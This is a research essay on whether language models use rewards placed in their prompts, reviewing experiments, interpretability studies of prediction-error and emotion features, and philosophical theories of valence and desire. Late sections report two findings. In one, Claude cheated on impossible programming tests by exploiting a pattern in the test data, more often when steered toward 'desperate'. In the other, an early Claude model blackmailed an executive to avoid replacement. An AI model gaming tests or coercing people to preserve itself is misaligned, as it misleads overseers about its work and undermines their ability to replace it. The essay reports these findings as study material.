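There were 100 problems in the Game of 24, and the model had 50 attempts at each. A problem counts as solved if any of those attempts solved it. This kind of "best so far" measure can make a method look as if it is learning when it isn't. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem and never gets any better. The probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is:

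1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

That can't be the whole explanation, because Best-of-N had the same advantage, and the true answer checker even picked out its successes. The alternating version also came first when Song and colleagues plotted the success of each current attempt, and its curve rose and fell as the instructions alternated.

ScienceWorld is a text simulation of simple science experiments. In one task, the model has to find water and change its state. It earns a few points for reaching the right room and 66 for focusing on the water. Most other actions earn nothing, and completing the task brings the total to 100. GPT-4.1 mini played 30 tasks of this kind. The table again shows the best return so far, averaged over tasks. The lead over Self-Refine was 5 points, much smaller than in the Game of 24.

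The method also did well at story writing, where quality is harder to define. The model had to write a coherent story in four paragraphs, each ending with one of four unrelated sentences. GPT-4.1 scored each story from 1 to 10. In later head-to-head comparisons by an automated judge, stories written with the method won 59% of the time against Reflexion and 94% against Best-of-N.

The advantage was less consistent on competition mathematics. With Qwen3-32B, the method solved 46.7% of the problems from AIME, an American contest for school students, and Self-Refine solved 43.3%, a difference of one problem in thirty. When the same model reasoned at length before answering, Self-Refine was ahead, 83.3% to 80%.

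### What happened when the scores were zero

Song and colleagues also found that performance dropped when they set every reward to 0, or when they kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. It was also much worse when they left out the rewards and only asked for a different answer each time. This last test matters because variety alone could raise a best-so-far score.

The two main versions and the one that used the exploitation instruction throughout produced the best curves. All three included true rewards and an instruction that mentioned getting higher ones, so the model may attend to reward partly because it was told to seek it.

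These tests support the claim that the reward matters, but they don't isolate its effect. Setting every reward to zero removes information, but it also marks every attempt as a failure, including the good steps. The test of variety alone removed the exploitation instruction as well as the rewards. A cleaner comparison would have kept the attempts and instructions the same and assigned the rewards to the wrong attempts.

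Another experiment made it harder to succeed without the score. GPT-4.1 mini was given the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ended and had to write their abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that appears in the model's. The best of 1,024 independent attempts averaged 0.44, Self-Refine reached 0.45 and Reflexion reached 0.46. With scores in the prompt, the model kept improving over 200 rounds and reached 0.59.

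This is their strongest result, since the model couldn't have remembered the abstracts and had no other way to check its guesses. But the measure, recall, doesn't penalize extra words, so longer abstracts tend to score higher, and Song and colleagues mention no limit on length. A model that learned from its scores to write longer abstracts would still be learning from reward. But abstracts might also get longer simply because the prompt fills up with earlier drafts, and a run without scores would have shown whether that happened.

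### Flipped, random and missing rewards

Kwon and colleagues ran the kind of control that was missing. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B programming problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, along with 40 tasks from ScienceWorld. The reward for a program was the fraction of automatic tests it passed. The model had 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task, with a growing record of its previous attempts.

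The four conditions differed in what the record showed as the reward. The first showed the true reward, which was 0.8 for a program that passed 80% of its tests. The second showed the flipped reward, which was 0.2 for the same program. The third showed a reward drawn at random from those that occur in the task, and the fourth showed no rewards.

The model did clearly better with any of these records than with none. On the programming tasks, it did slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones, but the curves stayed close together. On the final attempt, it scored higher with true rewards than with missing ones by 0.037 on HumanEval+, by 0.014 on MBPP+ and by about 2 points on ScienceWorld, where scores spanned roughly 80 points. None of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

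This is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one. For HumanEval+, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.056 to 0.130, so true rewards could have raised the share of tests passed by as much as 13 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 5.6.

### How only 14 pairs came to count as reward-sensitive

In a growing record, different rewards soon lead to different attempts. To separate the two, Kwon and colleagues also used a fixed record of five attempts per problem and changed only the rewards. They tested six models on 60 programming problems each, which makes 360 pairs of a problem and a model. They then sorted the pairs by average score:

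| Class | What happened | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | True rewards did worse than an empty prompt | 213 |
| Reward-agnostic | True rewards beat an empty prompt, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well | 133 |
| Reward-sensitive | True rewards beat an empty prompt, random rewards and flipped rewards | 14 |

(The definitions don't cover an exact tie with the empty prompt. Since the classes add up to 360, such ties presumably went into the first.)

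A pair counts as reward-agnostic if the model scores the same with true rewards as with random ones. Suppose a model scores 0.6 with an empty prompt, 0.9 with true rewards, 0.9 with random rewards and 0.3 with flipped rewards. The pair still counts as reward-agnostic, even though flipping the rewards greatly lowers the score.

Ties were probably common, because a program often passes either all its tests or none. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would come first among the three by luck in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved, which is 49. They came first in 14. Unless true rewards did harm, ties must explain most of the shortfall.

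So 14 out of 360 is a poor estimate of how often reward matters. The 213 pairs without improvement are also uninformative, because there was no gain that the reward could have caused. Llama-3.1-8B failed to improve on 50 of its 60 problems. When Kwon and colleagues applied the same classes to the runs with growing records, half of the improvements on MBPP+ were reward-sensitive. That is above the one-third expected by chance, though not by much.

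### Does a reward make the model repeat an attempt?

If a reward in the prompt works like reinforcement, the model should repeat highly rewarded attempts more often and poorly rewarded ones less often. Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B a fixed record of ten attempts at a programming problem and had it write 500 new programs. They counted how many had the same structure as the best or the worst attempt.

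| What the prompt contained | Copies of the worst attempt | Copies of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, this attempt placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

Showing the model the attempts without rewards made it repeat them, especially the worst one. When true rewards were added, it repeated the best attempt more often and the worst less often, as expected if rewards reinforce behavior. Flipping a reward moved these rates back. The effects are small in percentage points, but the best attempt appeared almost twice as often with its true reward as with a flipped one.

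They also measured the model's probabilities directly. For each attempt, they compared the log-probability of producing it when it was in the record with the log-probability when it wasn't, averaged over its tokens. Without rewards, showing the worst attempt raised this number by 0.416, which makes a typical token about 1.5 times as likely. With a falsely high reward beside the attempt, the increase was 0.474:

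(0.474 − 0.416) / 0.416 ≈ 0.14

This is the basis for their estimate that reward has at most about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt, which compares a false, high reward with no reward. With the true, low reward, the increase was 0.360, so the high reward added 0.114, or about 27% of 0.416. On either calculation, showing the attempt has a much larger effect than the reward.

Moving the best attempt to the end of the record raised its share of the new programs from 3.0% to 13.2% (an appendix table gives 14.9%). Kwon and colleagues conclude that position matters more than reward. But moving the worst attempt to the end raised its share only from 2.5% to 3.2%. If only position mattered, this move should have had a large effect too, especially since the model copied the worst attempt more than the best one when there were no rewards.

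The model may use rewards mainly for the last attempt in the prompt, or it may recognize good code in that position regardless of the reward label. Placing the best attempt last with a falsely low reward would distinguish between these explanations.

Discouraging copying had little effect. Labeling all ten attempts as failures lowered the share of programs that copied any of them from 30.5% to about 27%, and an instruction to try something different left it at about 30%. By comparison, 16.3% of programs matched an attempt when the prompt contained only the problem.

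### Scrambled attempts

The model also made fairly shallow use of the attempts. Kwon and colleagues damaged attempts from earlier runs by shuffling their lines, mixing two programs together or inserting a random token that stopped the code from running. On MBPP+, the average score was 0.245 with the original attempts and between 0.242 and 0.251 with the damaged ones. Attempts at a different problem lowered it to 0.122.

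They interpret this as ordinary in-context learning, in which examples help mainly by showing what sort of answer the task calls for. Earlier research found that models can learn from worked examples almost as well when the labels are random. On this view, a reward in the prompt is another label, and the model mostly doesn't need it.

The evidence from ScienceWorld is weaker. Attempts at a different task gave an average of −43.0, compared with −42.2 for attempts at the right one, so even matching the task made little difference on this benchmark.

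### Why the two studies disagree

The main differences in design are these:

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen-3.5-9B |
| Tasks | Number puzzles, writing, science simulation, mathematics | Programming, science simulation |
| Rewards | One per step in puzzles and simulation, one per story | One per attempt |
| Attempts in the prompt | As many as fit | 10 for programming, all for ScienceWorld |
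| Changed rewards | All set to 0, or left out with only an exploration instruction | Flipped, random or missing |
| Main measure in these tests | Best attempt so far | Current attempt |

Model size may affect whether a language model uses the scores in its prompt. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, gave Gemma 2 models slot-machine tasks with the past rewards written in the prompt. When one action appeared many times in the prompt, the 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. It mostly chose the action with the best rewards among those it had already tried, which requires using the rewards in the prompt, but it was slow to try new actions.

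Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and no model they knew to have more than 100 billion. The results from their stronger commercial models don't clearly support an explanation based on ability, though. GPT-5 mini improved on 39 of its 60 problems, but only 2 of those 39 were reward-sensitive. The ties make this result hard to interpret either way.

The instructions probably explain less. In their version of ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues already asked the model in the prompt to imitate attempts with high returns and avoid those with low ones. They report that rewards still made little difference when they explicitly asked the model to explore, to exploit or to reason about the rewards.

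Letting the model reason before it answers may matter more. In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues limited each reply to 32 tokens and asked for an action without an explanation. When they let the model write a short thought before its answer in a programming test, copies of the best attempt rose from 3.0% to 5.7%, and copies of the worst fell from 2.5% to 1.3%. This test had no version with flipped rewards, so the model may have used the rewards better or just judged the code better.

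The form of the reward matters too. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words ranging from "failure" to "success", flipping the words did harm performance, so the model could evidently use the words more easily than the numbers. The level of detail also differs, since the scores in the Game of 24 pointed to a particular step, while one number for a whole program doesn't show which line was wrong.

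The two ScienceWorld experiments also differ in how much serious mistakes affect the reported scores. In Kwon and colleagues' tests with fixed records, Qwen-3.5-9B averaged between −32 and −68, because a serious mistake can bring a penalty of −100. An agent that often makes such mistakes may gain little from knowing which attempt earned a few more points. Song and colleagues report the best score so far, so one good attempt can hide many serious mistakes.

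I think the most important difference is how much the reward adds to what the model can work out from the attempt. A capable model can often see what is wrong with a program, so the test score may be mostly redundant, as past rewards were for the running robots in the last section. When the category names in Banking77 were replaced with meaningless codes, only the feedback could show which code was right, and the models still learned. Similarly, only the score contained information about the real text of the unseen abstracts.

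Redundancy doesn't explain everything. If a model relied on the scores, false ones should mislead it, even if it could do the task without them. Flipping the scores hardly misled Qwen-3.5-9B, so it seems to have given them little weight, at least when it also had the programs.

### Later prompting methods and trained models

Newer prompting methods don't settle the dispute, because they change several things at once. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) had a model practice on questions similar to the one it had to answer. The model answered each practice question eight times, and software treated the most common answer as correct. The model then received feedback on whether each answer matched, and wrote comments on its own reasoning.

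With this method, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of AIME problems rose from 7.9% to 18.8%. The gain could have come from the rewards, the comments, the related questions or the majority vote that picks the final answer. Performance declined in later rounds as the prompt grew. The method worked best when the most similar question came last, which fits the large effect of position on copying.

A model can also be trained to use its record. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies the training objective of RL² to language models, which are trained to maximize their total reward over several episodes of a task. Training Qwen3-4B this way worked better than prompting or ordinary reinforcement learning in all the environments tested, including the puzzle game Minesweeper.

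*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to maximize only the reward from the final episode, which gives it an incentive to use the earlier episodes to gather information. The model's prompt contains its past episodes and written reflections on them. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the model acts on a full transcript of its earlier episodes, and its weights stay fixed during the test.

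Ordinary reinforcement learning can also change how a model uses its context. Schmied and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on slot-machine tasks. When the most frequent action in the context had appeared up to ten times, the model chose it 35% of the time after training, down from 70%. It still strongly favored actions that had been repeated more than ten times.

These trained models are the most likely to be sensitive to rewards in their prompts, because their training favors any use of the record that improves results. But the record also contains observations, such as which Minesweeper squares were safe. A model could improve a great deal from those without using the scores, so trained models need the same tests with false rewards.

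### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive test needs a task in which the attempts alone give no clue about what earns reward. For example, a model could write short stories and receive a point for each sentence that mentions water, without being told the rule. It could discover the rule only by comparing several stories and their scores.

The experimenter would compare true rewards, flipped rewards, missing rewards and the true rewards shuffled among the stories. Shuffling is better than setting every reward to 0 because it keeps the same numbers in the prompt and removes only their connection to the stories. All the conditions should use the same instructions. One half of the experiment should use a fixed set of stories, so that only the rewards differ, and the other half should let the record grow as it would in normal use. The experimenter should measure the score of the current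 story.

If the model learns from reward, water should appear more often with true rewards than with no rewards, and less often with flipped rewards than with none. If only the old attempts matter, all four conditions should give about the same result.

The same models should then repeat the test on programming problems, with and without room to reason. This needs many more problems than before. Kwon and colleagues' interval for HumanEval+ extended about 0.093 on either side of its center with 40 problems. Narrowing that to 0.03 would take roughly:

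40 × (0.093 / 0.03)² ≈ 384 problems

If a model follows the hidden rule but is unaffected by false scores on its programs, it can learn from rewards in its prompt but mostly doesn't when it can judge the work itself. If even a large model with room to reason never finds the rule, Kwon and colleagues' conclusion would extend well beyond the small models and programming tasks they mainly tested.

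## What a language model represents when it reads a reward

If changing a score in the prompt changes a model's next answer, the model must have processed the score, but it may represent a high score as good or only as a useful fact about the task. To find out which, researchers examine the model's activations while it reads.

### Prediction errors in a two-step game

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) ran an early study of this kind on Llama 3 70B. Llama played a text game in which it picked left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then left or right again to earn points. The first pick never earned points by itself. The prompt included a record of past episodes, and software made random picks in the first seven episodes to give Llama something to learn from. Over 100 runs of 30 episodes, Llama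 did much better than chance and often found the best route. The smaller 8-billion-parameter version did roughly as well as chance.

Temporal difference learning is one way to learn such a game. Its prediction error after one step is:

δ = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the return the player expects from taking action a in situation s, and r is the reward that followed. The middle term is the value of the best action in the new situation, s′. The discount γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

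Suppose the player expects 4 points from going left at the start, and 9 from going right once it reaches the apple. It goes left and reaches the apple, earning nothing yet:

δ = 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 4 = 4.91

The error is positive even though the player received no points, because being at the apple is worth more than the player's old estimate implied. The learning rule then raises that estimate by a tenth of the error, from 4 to about 4.49. If the player now goes right and receives the expected 9 points, the error is 0.

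Demircan and colleagues fitted this rule to Llama's choices. It predicted them better than a version that counted only immediate rewards, while a rule that repeated earlier choices did worse than chance. The researchers then calculated the errors the first rule would have produced, averaged them over the last four steps, and searched Llama's activations for something similar.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders for the search. These are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature that best matched the prediction error, with a correlation of 0.58, was in the 34th of Llama's 80 layers. Its activation jumped when the researchers changed the points or the routes partway through a game.

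A correlation of 0.58 means that the feature and the error share about a third of their variation (0.58² ≈ 0.34). When Demircan and colleagues set the feature to zero, Llama played significantly worse and its choices fitted the learning rule less well. Setting the least correlated feature in the same layer to zero did not worsen the fit. These results are good evidence that Llama uses the feature to play, but weaker evidence that it follows the formula, because a feature that tracked recent high scores would also correlate with the error and help in the game.

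### Prediction errors without rewards

In another of their experiments, Llama predicted the moves of a separate program that was learning to cross a grid, where it got +1 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. Llama predicted the moves better when the record included the true rewards than when it included random ones. Swapping the signs seems to have hurt its predictions less than removing the rewards. That makes sense if Llama used the numbers as clues, because the goal still stands out as the only square that gives −1.

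Features with correlations of 0.75 or more appeared in this task, and Llama predicted less accurately without them. These prediction errors were about another program's rewards, so a model can represent such an error without gaining or losing anything itself.

The last experiment had no rewards. Llama read a long list of words such as "cake", "horse" and "gift" and had to predict the next one. The list was made from 15 words in three groups, and each word had four possible successors, so the best possible accuracy was 25%. Llama reached 24.3%.

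The formula still applies when counting appearances of a word instead of points. A positive error for "horse" then means that "horse" will probably appear sooner or more often than expected. Some features in Llama correlated with these errors at up to 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a simpler measure of how improbable each step was. When Demircan and colleagues switched off the feature that matched best, accuracy fell to 18.9%.

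A prediction error need not have any valence, since the appearance of "horse" is neither good nor bad. The feature in the apple game might still be specific to reward. Demircan and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for each task, so their results can't show whether Llama used the same features for points and for words. One could test this by checking whether the apple-game feature stays inactive on the word lists.

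Researchers have since found related signals in other models, including the dopamine neurons that Xu and colleagues found without putting any reward in the context. Jiang and colleagues did use rewards in the context to find their value axis in Qwen3-8B. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt.

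To calculate the axis, they took the first paragraph after the assistant had discovered the rule and subtracted Qwen's average activations before the dash from its average activations after it. The +1 for the paragraph has not yet arrived at that point, so the axis reflects an expectation of success rather than the receipt of a reward. On mathematics problems, steering Qwen towards high value made it less likely to backtrack, and steering it towards low value had the opposite effect.

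### Attention to high and low scores

Song and colleagues, who found that scores in the prompt improved models' answers, also tested whether the scores affect attention. Each transformer layer has many attention heads, which compute attention separately with their own weights. Song and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B prompts containing five earlier stories, each with a random score of 1 or 10. They measured each head's attention to each story and subtracted its attention when every score was 1.

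Song and colleagues tested 2,048 attention heads and found a statistically significant correlation between attention and score in 597 of them, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these, 249 attended more to stories with high scores and 348 to stories with low scores. They compare this split with reinforcement learning from both successes and failures.

Because the scores were random, the quality of the stories can't explain the result. The scores must have changed the attention, at least in many of these heads. The change could be tiny, though, because with 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is statistically significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attention.

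The correlation also does not show what the heads respond to. A 10 was the only label that differed from the comparison prompt, so a head might react to an unusual number without representing its worth. An experimenter could test this by adding an instruction that low scores are better. Heads that represent worth should then respond more strongly to stories marked 1 than to stories marked 10. Song and colleagues also did not switch off any of the heads, so it is unknown whether the heads help improve the answers.

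### Uneven and relative values

Two studies looked for signs of valuation in the choices of older models. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) had Claude v1.3 choose between slot machines that paid either half a dollar or nothing. They fitted a learning rule to its choices and found a learning rate of 0.87 for results that were better than expected and 0.10 for results that were worse.

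Suppose the model expects 0.25 from a machine. The estimates after a win and after a loss are:

win: 0.25 + 0.87 × (0.5 − 0.25) ≈ 0.47

loss: 0.25 + 0.10 × (0 − 0.25) = 0.225

A win therefore changes the estimate almost nine times as much as a loss. When the prompt also showed what the other machine would have paid, bad results from that machine changed its estimate more than good ones. When the prompt described somebody else playing, good and bad results had equal effects. People show similar patterns.

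Schubert and colleagues also trained small transformers to maximize reward on such tasks, using RL², and these networks developed the same three patterns. Uneven learning may therefore be a good strategy for this kind of game rather than a sign that Claude treated its own winnings as special. The learning rates are also inferred from choices, and a habit of repeating earlier picks could look much like indifference to losses.

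Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, tested whether models value a payment by comparing it with the alternatives. For example, suppose one machine pays about $20 and always appears beside one that pays $15, while another pays about $30 and always appears beside one that pays $35. If the $20 and $30 machines are then offered together, a player who wants money should take the $30 one, but a player who has learned only which machines usually pay more than the one beside them will take the $20 one.

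People often make this mistake, and so did the four models, which included GPT-4. In one task, the models chose the machine with the better record against its neighbor 72.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a perfect player. The models' rate rose to 92.6% when the prompt stated which machine had paid more in each round. Across all five tasks, including this information raised accuracy during learning from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered it from 77.1% to 73.4% in a final test that mixed the pairs.

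So the same number can have different effects depending on what else was on offer, which a record of its size alone wouldn't produce. But a model can work out that 20 is more than 15 without valuing either, and in some prompts it didn't have to work this out. Neither study changed what a dollar was worth to the player, as a devaluation test would.

### Desperation after failed tests

Rolls's theory is about the state that a reward or its absence produces, and so far none of these signals looks much like an emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked directly for emotion-like states in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

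They listed 171 words for emotions and, for each word, had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. To get each word's emotion vector, they averaged the model's activations over that word's stories, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the mean for all the emotions and removed the main patterns of variation that appear in emotionally neutral text.

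The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking Tylenol, raising the number of milligrams from safe to dangerous strengthened the "afraid" vector and weakened the "calm" vector. The main dimension along which the vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because simpler models of word meaning would probably show the same arrangement.

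Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a programming task in which Claude had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. Activation of the "desperate" vector started low, rose after each failure and peaked as Claude considered a shortcut that worked only because of a pattern in the test data. It fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

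In steering experiments on similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less. Reducing "calm" led to cheating with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much as reducing "calm" did, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so the effect can't come only from emotional words in the text.

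In some ways, this state closely fits Rolls's account of states caused by the omission of a reward. The test results depend on what Claude does, Claude doesn't get a pass, and the resulting state changes its next attempt. Rolls also holds that a missed reward can make an animal try harder, and Claude's search for shortcuts could be the equivalent.

But a reward can be missed only if it was expected, and Anthropic does not report measuring what Claude expected. The vector also became active when Claude was using up its token budget, which looks more like a threat than a missed reward. Perhaps it represents any situation in which a person would be desperate. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could compare the same failure in two prompts, one where Claude has good reason to expect a pass and one where it is told that the tests are broken and always fail. If the vector represents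 a missed reward, it should be more active in the first prompt. To test devaluation, the experimenter could add a third prompt telling Claude that the results no longer count.

Another difficulty is persistence. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or next few words and don't keep a lasting record of Claude's state. They note that attention gives a transformer access to its earlier activations, so an earlier failure can still have an effect. That might be enough for Rolls, whose theory requires the state to bridge a delay but doesn't say it must do so through continuous activity.

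In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object on other grounds. They argue that an emotion reorganizes how a person thinks. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions. In their view, the vectors are concepts of emotions that influence the text as any other part of the context would. They would accept sustained changes in a model's attention, processing speed and kinds of response as evidence of emotion.

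Their standard is reasonable, but they conclude too quickly that models don't meet it. They are right that each forward pass has a fixed structure, but the attention inside it varies, as Song and colleagues' experiment with random scores showed. A model can also write more or less reasoning before it answers. Researchers could measure whether the "desperate" vector narrows attention or shortens deliberation.

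### Williams's criteria for functional valence

In a paper from October 2026, Iwan Williams asks what it would take for a language model to have functional valence, meaning states with the causal role of pleasant or unpleasant ones, whether or not anything is felt. At a minimum, the model needs internal states that differ between good and bad, vary in strength, come and go, and respond to events in a systematic way without anyone asking about them. Williams thinks the emotion vectors and the welfare axis of Han and colleagues meet these requirements. But a belief that a character is sad would meet them too, so Williams adds stricter criteria.

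**Motivational role** is the criterion behind Williams's doubts about the welfare axis. Valence should lead a system to seek more or less of something, and some of this behavior should target the valenced state itself, as when somebody takes a painkiller without treating the injury. None of the studies that Williams examines tested for behavior that targets the state itself.

The results for the emotion vectors are mixed. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed an executive 22% of the time to avoid being replaced. Steering with "desperate" increased the rate, but steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced it, so whether an emotion is positive or negative can't explain the behavior.

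Another experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues gives better evidence. Claude chose between pairs from a list of 64 activities, and the researchers used its choices to rate each activity on the Elo scale used for chess players. The least popular activity had 583 points and one of the favorites had 2,465. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The vectors therefore affect what the model chooses, but the effect could still be a matter of description if the "blissful" vector makes an activity read as blissful for whoever does it.

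**Common currency.** Animals have to choose between unlike things, such as food and rest, and many theorists think they do so by valuing each on a single scale. Some think this value is pleasure. In a study that Williams discusses, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of past conversations and asked which had made them happier. The answers were consistent enough to place the conversations on one scale. When models had the option to end a conversation, they more often ended those that ranked low.

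A consistent ranking doesn't show that the model used a scale to make its choices. The question also presupposes that the model can be happy, which could prompt it to answer as if it can. Ren and colleagues found that the ranking could be read from the models' activations, but they didn't change those activations to see whether the choices changed. Gilg and colleagues (2026) did change activations, by steering along a particular direction. This shifted the choices of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model but not those of a larger Qwen model, and removing the direction from Gemma hardly affected its ordinary choices. Williams considers this the best evidence so far for a common currency, but thinks a common currency is only a weak sign of valence.

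Being in pain is different from believing that somebody else is in pain. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, but uses the same representations whether the speaker is Claude, the user or a character in a story. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector was active first when Claude read another person's desperate emails, and later when Claude made its own decision.

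Williams doesn't treat this as decisive, since people probably also use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's. But one would expect shared vectors if the model only has beliefs about how characters feel.

**Role-play.** An actor can portray pain without being in pain. The same vectors are active when Claude expresses sadness as itself and when a user asks it to play a sad character. On one view, everything a chatbot does is such a performance, because training has taught a text predictor to play a character, the Assistant. Williams leans towards this view, partly because models seem to represent the character they are playing in a fairly small part of their activations, as a performer might keep a role in mind. Human personalities don't seem to work like that.

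Williams also lists ways moods affect people and animals. For example, a bad mood makes them more likely to remember bad events and to read an ambiguous signal as bad news. Nobody had tested the proposed valence states for these effects. Williams concludes that the current evidence does not establish functional valence in language models, but finds no conclusive evidence against it.

### The case for functional emotions

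Defenders can reply that the criteria require more than Sofroniew and colleagues claimed. They define "functional emotions" as patterns of behavior modeled on those of a person with an emotion and produced by representations of emotion concepts, and they say explicitly that these may work very differently from human emotions. The steering results are enough to support a claim about functional emotions in this sense. Defenders can add that fake test results from Claude cause a programmer the same problem whether the desperation behind them was real or played.

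The stronger reply is that any mental states in these systems belong to the character and not to the network that produces it, as some philosophers, including Beckmann and Butlin, think. If they are right, it is no objection that the states change when the character changes, or that several characters share the same vectors. The Assistant's desperation would be its own, much as two people can have similar brain mechanisms and separate pains.

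Williams accepts that role-played states could be just as dangerous as states that belong to the system itself, but argues that the difference still matters. Performed desperation should depend on what the role calls for, so changing the character could remove it, while a state that belongs to the system should survive the change. The difference also matters for welfare if a being's moral status depends on how it works inside and not only on how it behaves.

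The ownership reply is a fair answer to the objection about shared vectors, but it doesn't address the motivational criterion. Even if the desperation belongs to the Assistant, it is an emotion in Rolls's sense only if the Assistant was acting in order to pass the tests.

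## Whether a perceived reward is information, an instruction or a valued outcome

Suppose a model reads "Reward: 3" beside one answer and "Reward: 9" beside another, and its next answer resembles the one that scored 9. It may have taken the 9 as evidence about what makes a good answer. It may have been following an instruction to score highly. Or it may want high scores, as a hungry rat wants food. All three explanations fit the behavior, but only the last makes the score a goal in Rolls's sense.

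The argument that a score in the context comes closer to a goal than a training-only reward has three premises:

1. A goal has to be able to reach the system that acts.
2. A reward in the context reaches that system, and a training-only reward does not.
3. A signal that a system receives, represents and uses to choose later actions is nearer to a goal than a signal it never receives.

### Does a goal have to reach the system that acts?

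A reinforcer has to reach an animal to strengthen its behavior. But people also have goals whose outcome they will never learn, such as wanting their children to do well after their own death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the more extreme example of someone who wants never to have been born. To have such a goal, a person only has to represent the outcome, so the requirement that an outcome reach the individual holds for reinforcers but not for all goals.

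One can also object that the network and its optimizer form a single learner, which receives every reward. The learner's boundary is partly a choice, and Haas notes that researchers often count parts of an agent's own body as its environment. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares a kind of learning program that predicts the results of its actions to an agent with desires plus a little demon that manipulates them. In this comparison, the agent and the demon are separate parts of one system. But a learner that includes the optimizer usually exists only during training, whereas a rat keeps its whole learning system for life.

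### Rewards a model knows about but never receives

A language model can learn about its own training from text. For example, a prompt might explain that a grader gives one point for each source an answer cites, and that the model will never see its score. If the model adds citations to earn points, a reward used only in training is guiding its action, even though the score never enters the context. The model might also work out the grader's rule without being told.

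Some training methods use a critic, a component that learns to predict future reward and often shares weights with the policy. The policy may then have a prediction of reward available while it acts, even though it never receives the reward.

A model sees the number a grader awards only if that number is in its context, but it can represent other things about the reward without seeing the number. In Rolls's terms, the points could in principle motivate a model that knows about its grader, but receiving them couldn't produce an emotion, because the model never finds out whether it got them. A model given a record of old scores does see the scores, but it may never have acted to obtain them.

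### Useful signals and wanted outcomes

The premise that receiving, representing and using a signal brings it closer to being a goal is false as it stands. A driver who sees a road sign represents its content and uses it to choose the next turn. The driver wants to reach the town, which they may never have seen, and doesn't want the sign itself. If the premise were true, the sign would be closer to being the driver's goal than the town is.

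A score in the context is still a better candidate for a reinforcer than a reward the model knows nothing about, because a reinforcer has to reach the system and affect its later actions, and the score can do both. That doesn't mean the model wants the score. The transformer that copied a reward-minimizing agent also received its rewards and used them, but it acted to keep them low.

Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, distinguishes between representing facts and representing those facts as better or worse. An experiment described in Haas's earlier guide suggests how to tell the difference. When one eye is shown a picture of a face and the other a house, people see the two pictures alternate. They tend to see a picture more if experimenters reward it, and to see the other one if experimenters punish it. Haas argues that the reward and the punishment are more than additional information,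 because both can indicate equally well which picture is showing, yet they push perception in opposite directions.

### Schroeder's theory of desire

According to the most widely held theory of desire, wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed a different theory in 2004, building on work by Fred Dretske. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an organism desires an outcome if it uses representations of that outcome to drive reward-based learning. In people, the dopamine system produces the learning signal. On this theory, action and pleasure are normal effects of a desire, not what makes it a desire. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly compare the theory to the discovery that water is H2O, which nobody could have made by thinking about the word "water".

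Tan's *Can machines have desires?* applies the theory to computer programs. Tan describes heroin users in a hospital who pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a 3.75-milligram dose of morphine, though they had separately rated that dose worthless. They would not do the same for salt water. Tan concludes that something can be a reward without giving pleasure. Tan also argues that a reward needn't strengthen any tendency to act, using the philosopher Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers, who can't move but feel hope on a sunny day and despair on a cloudy one.

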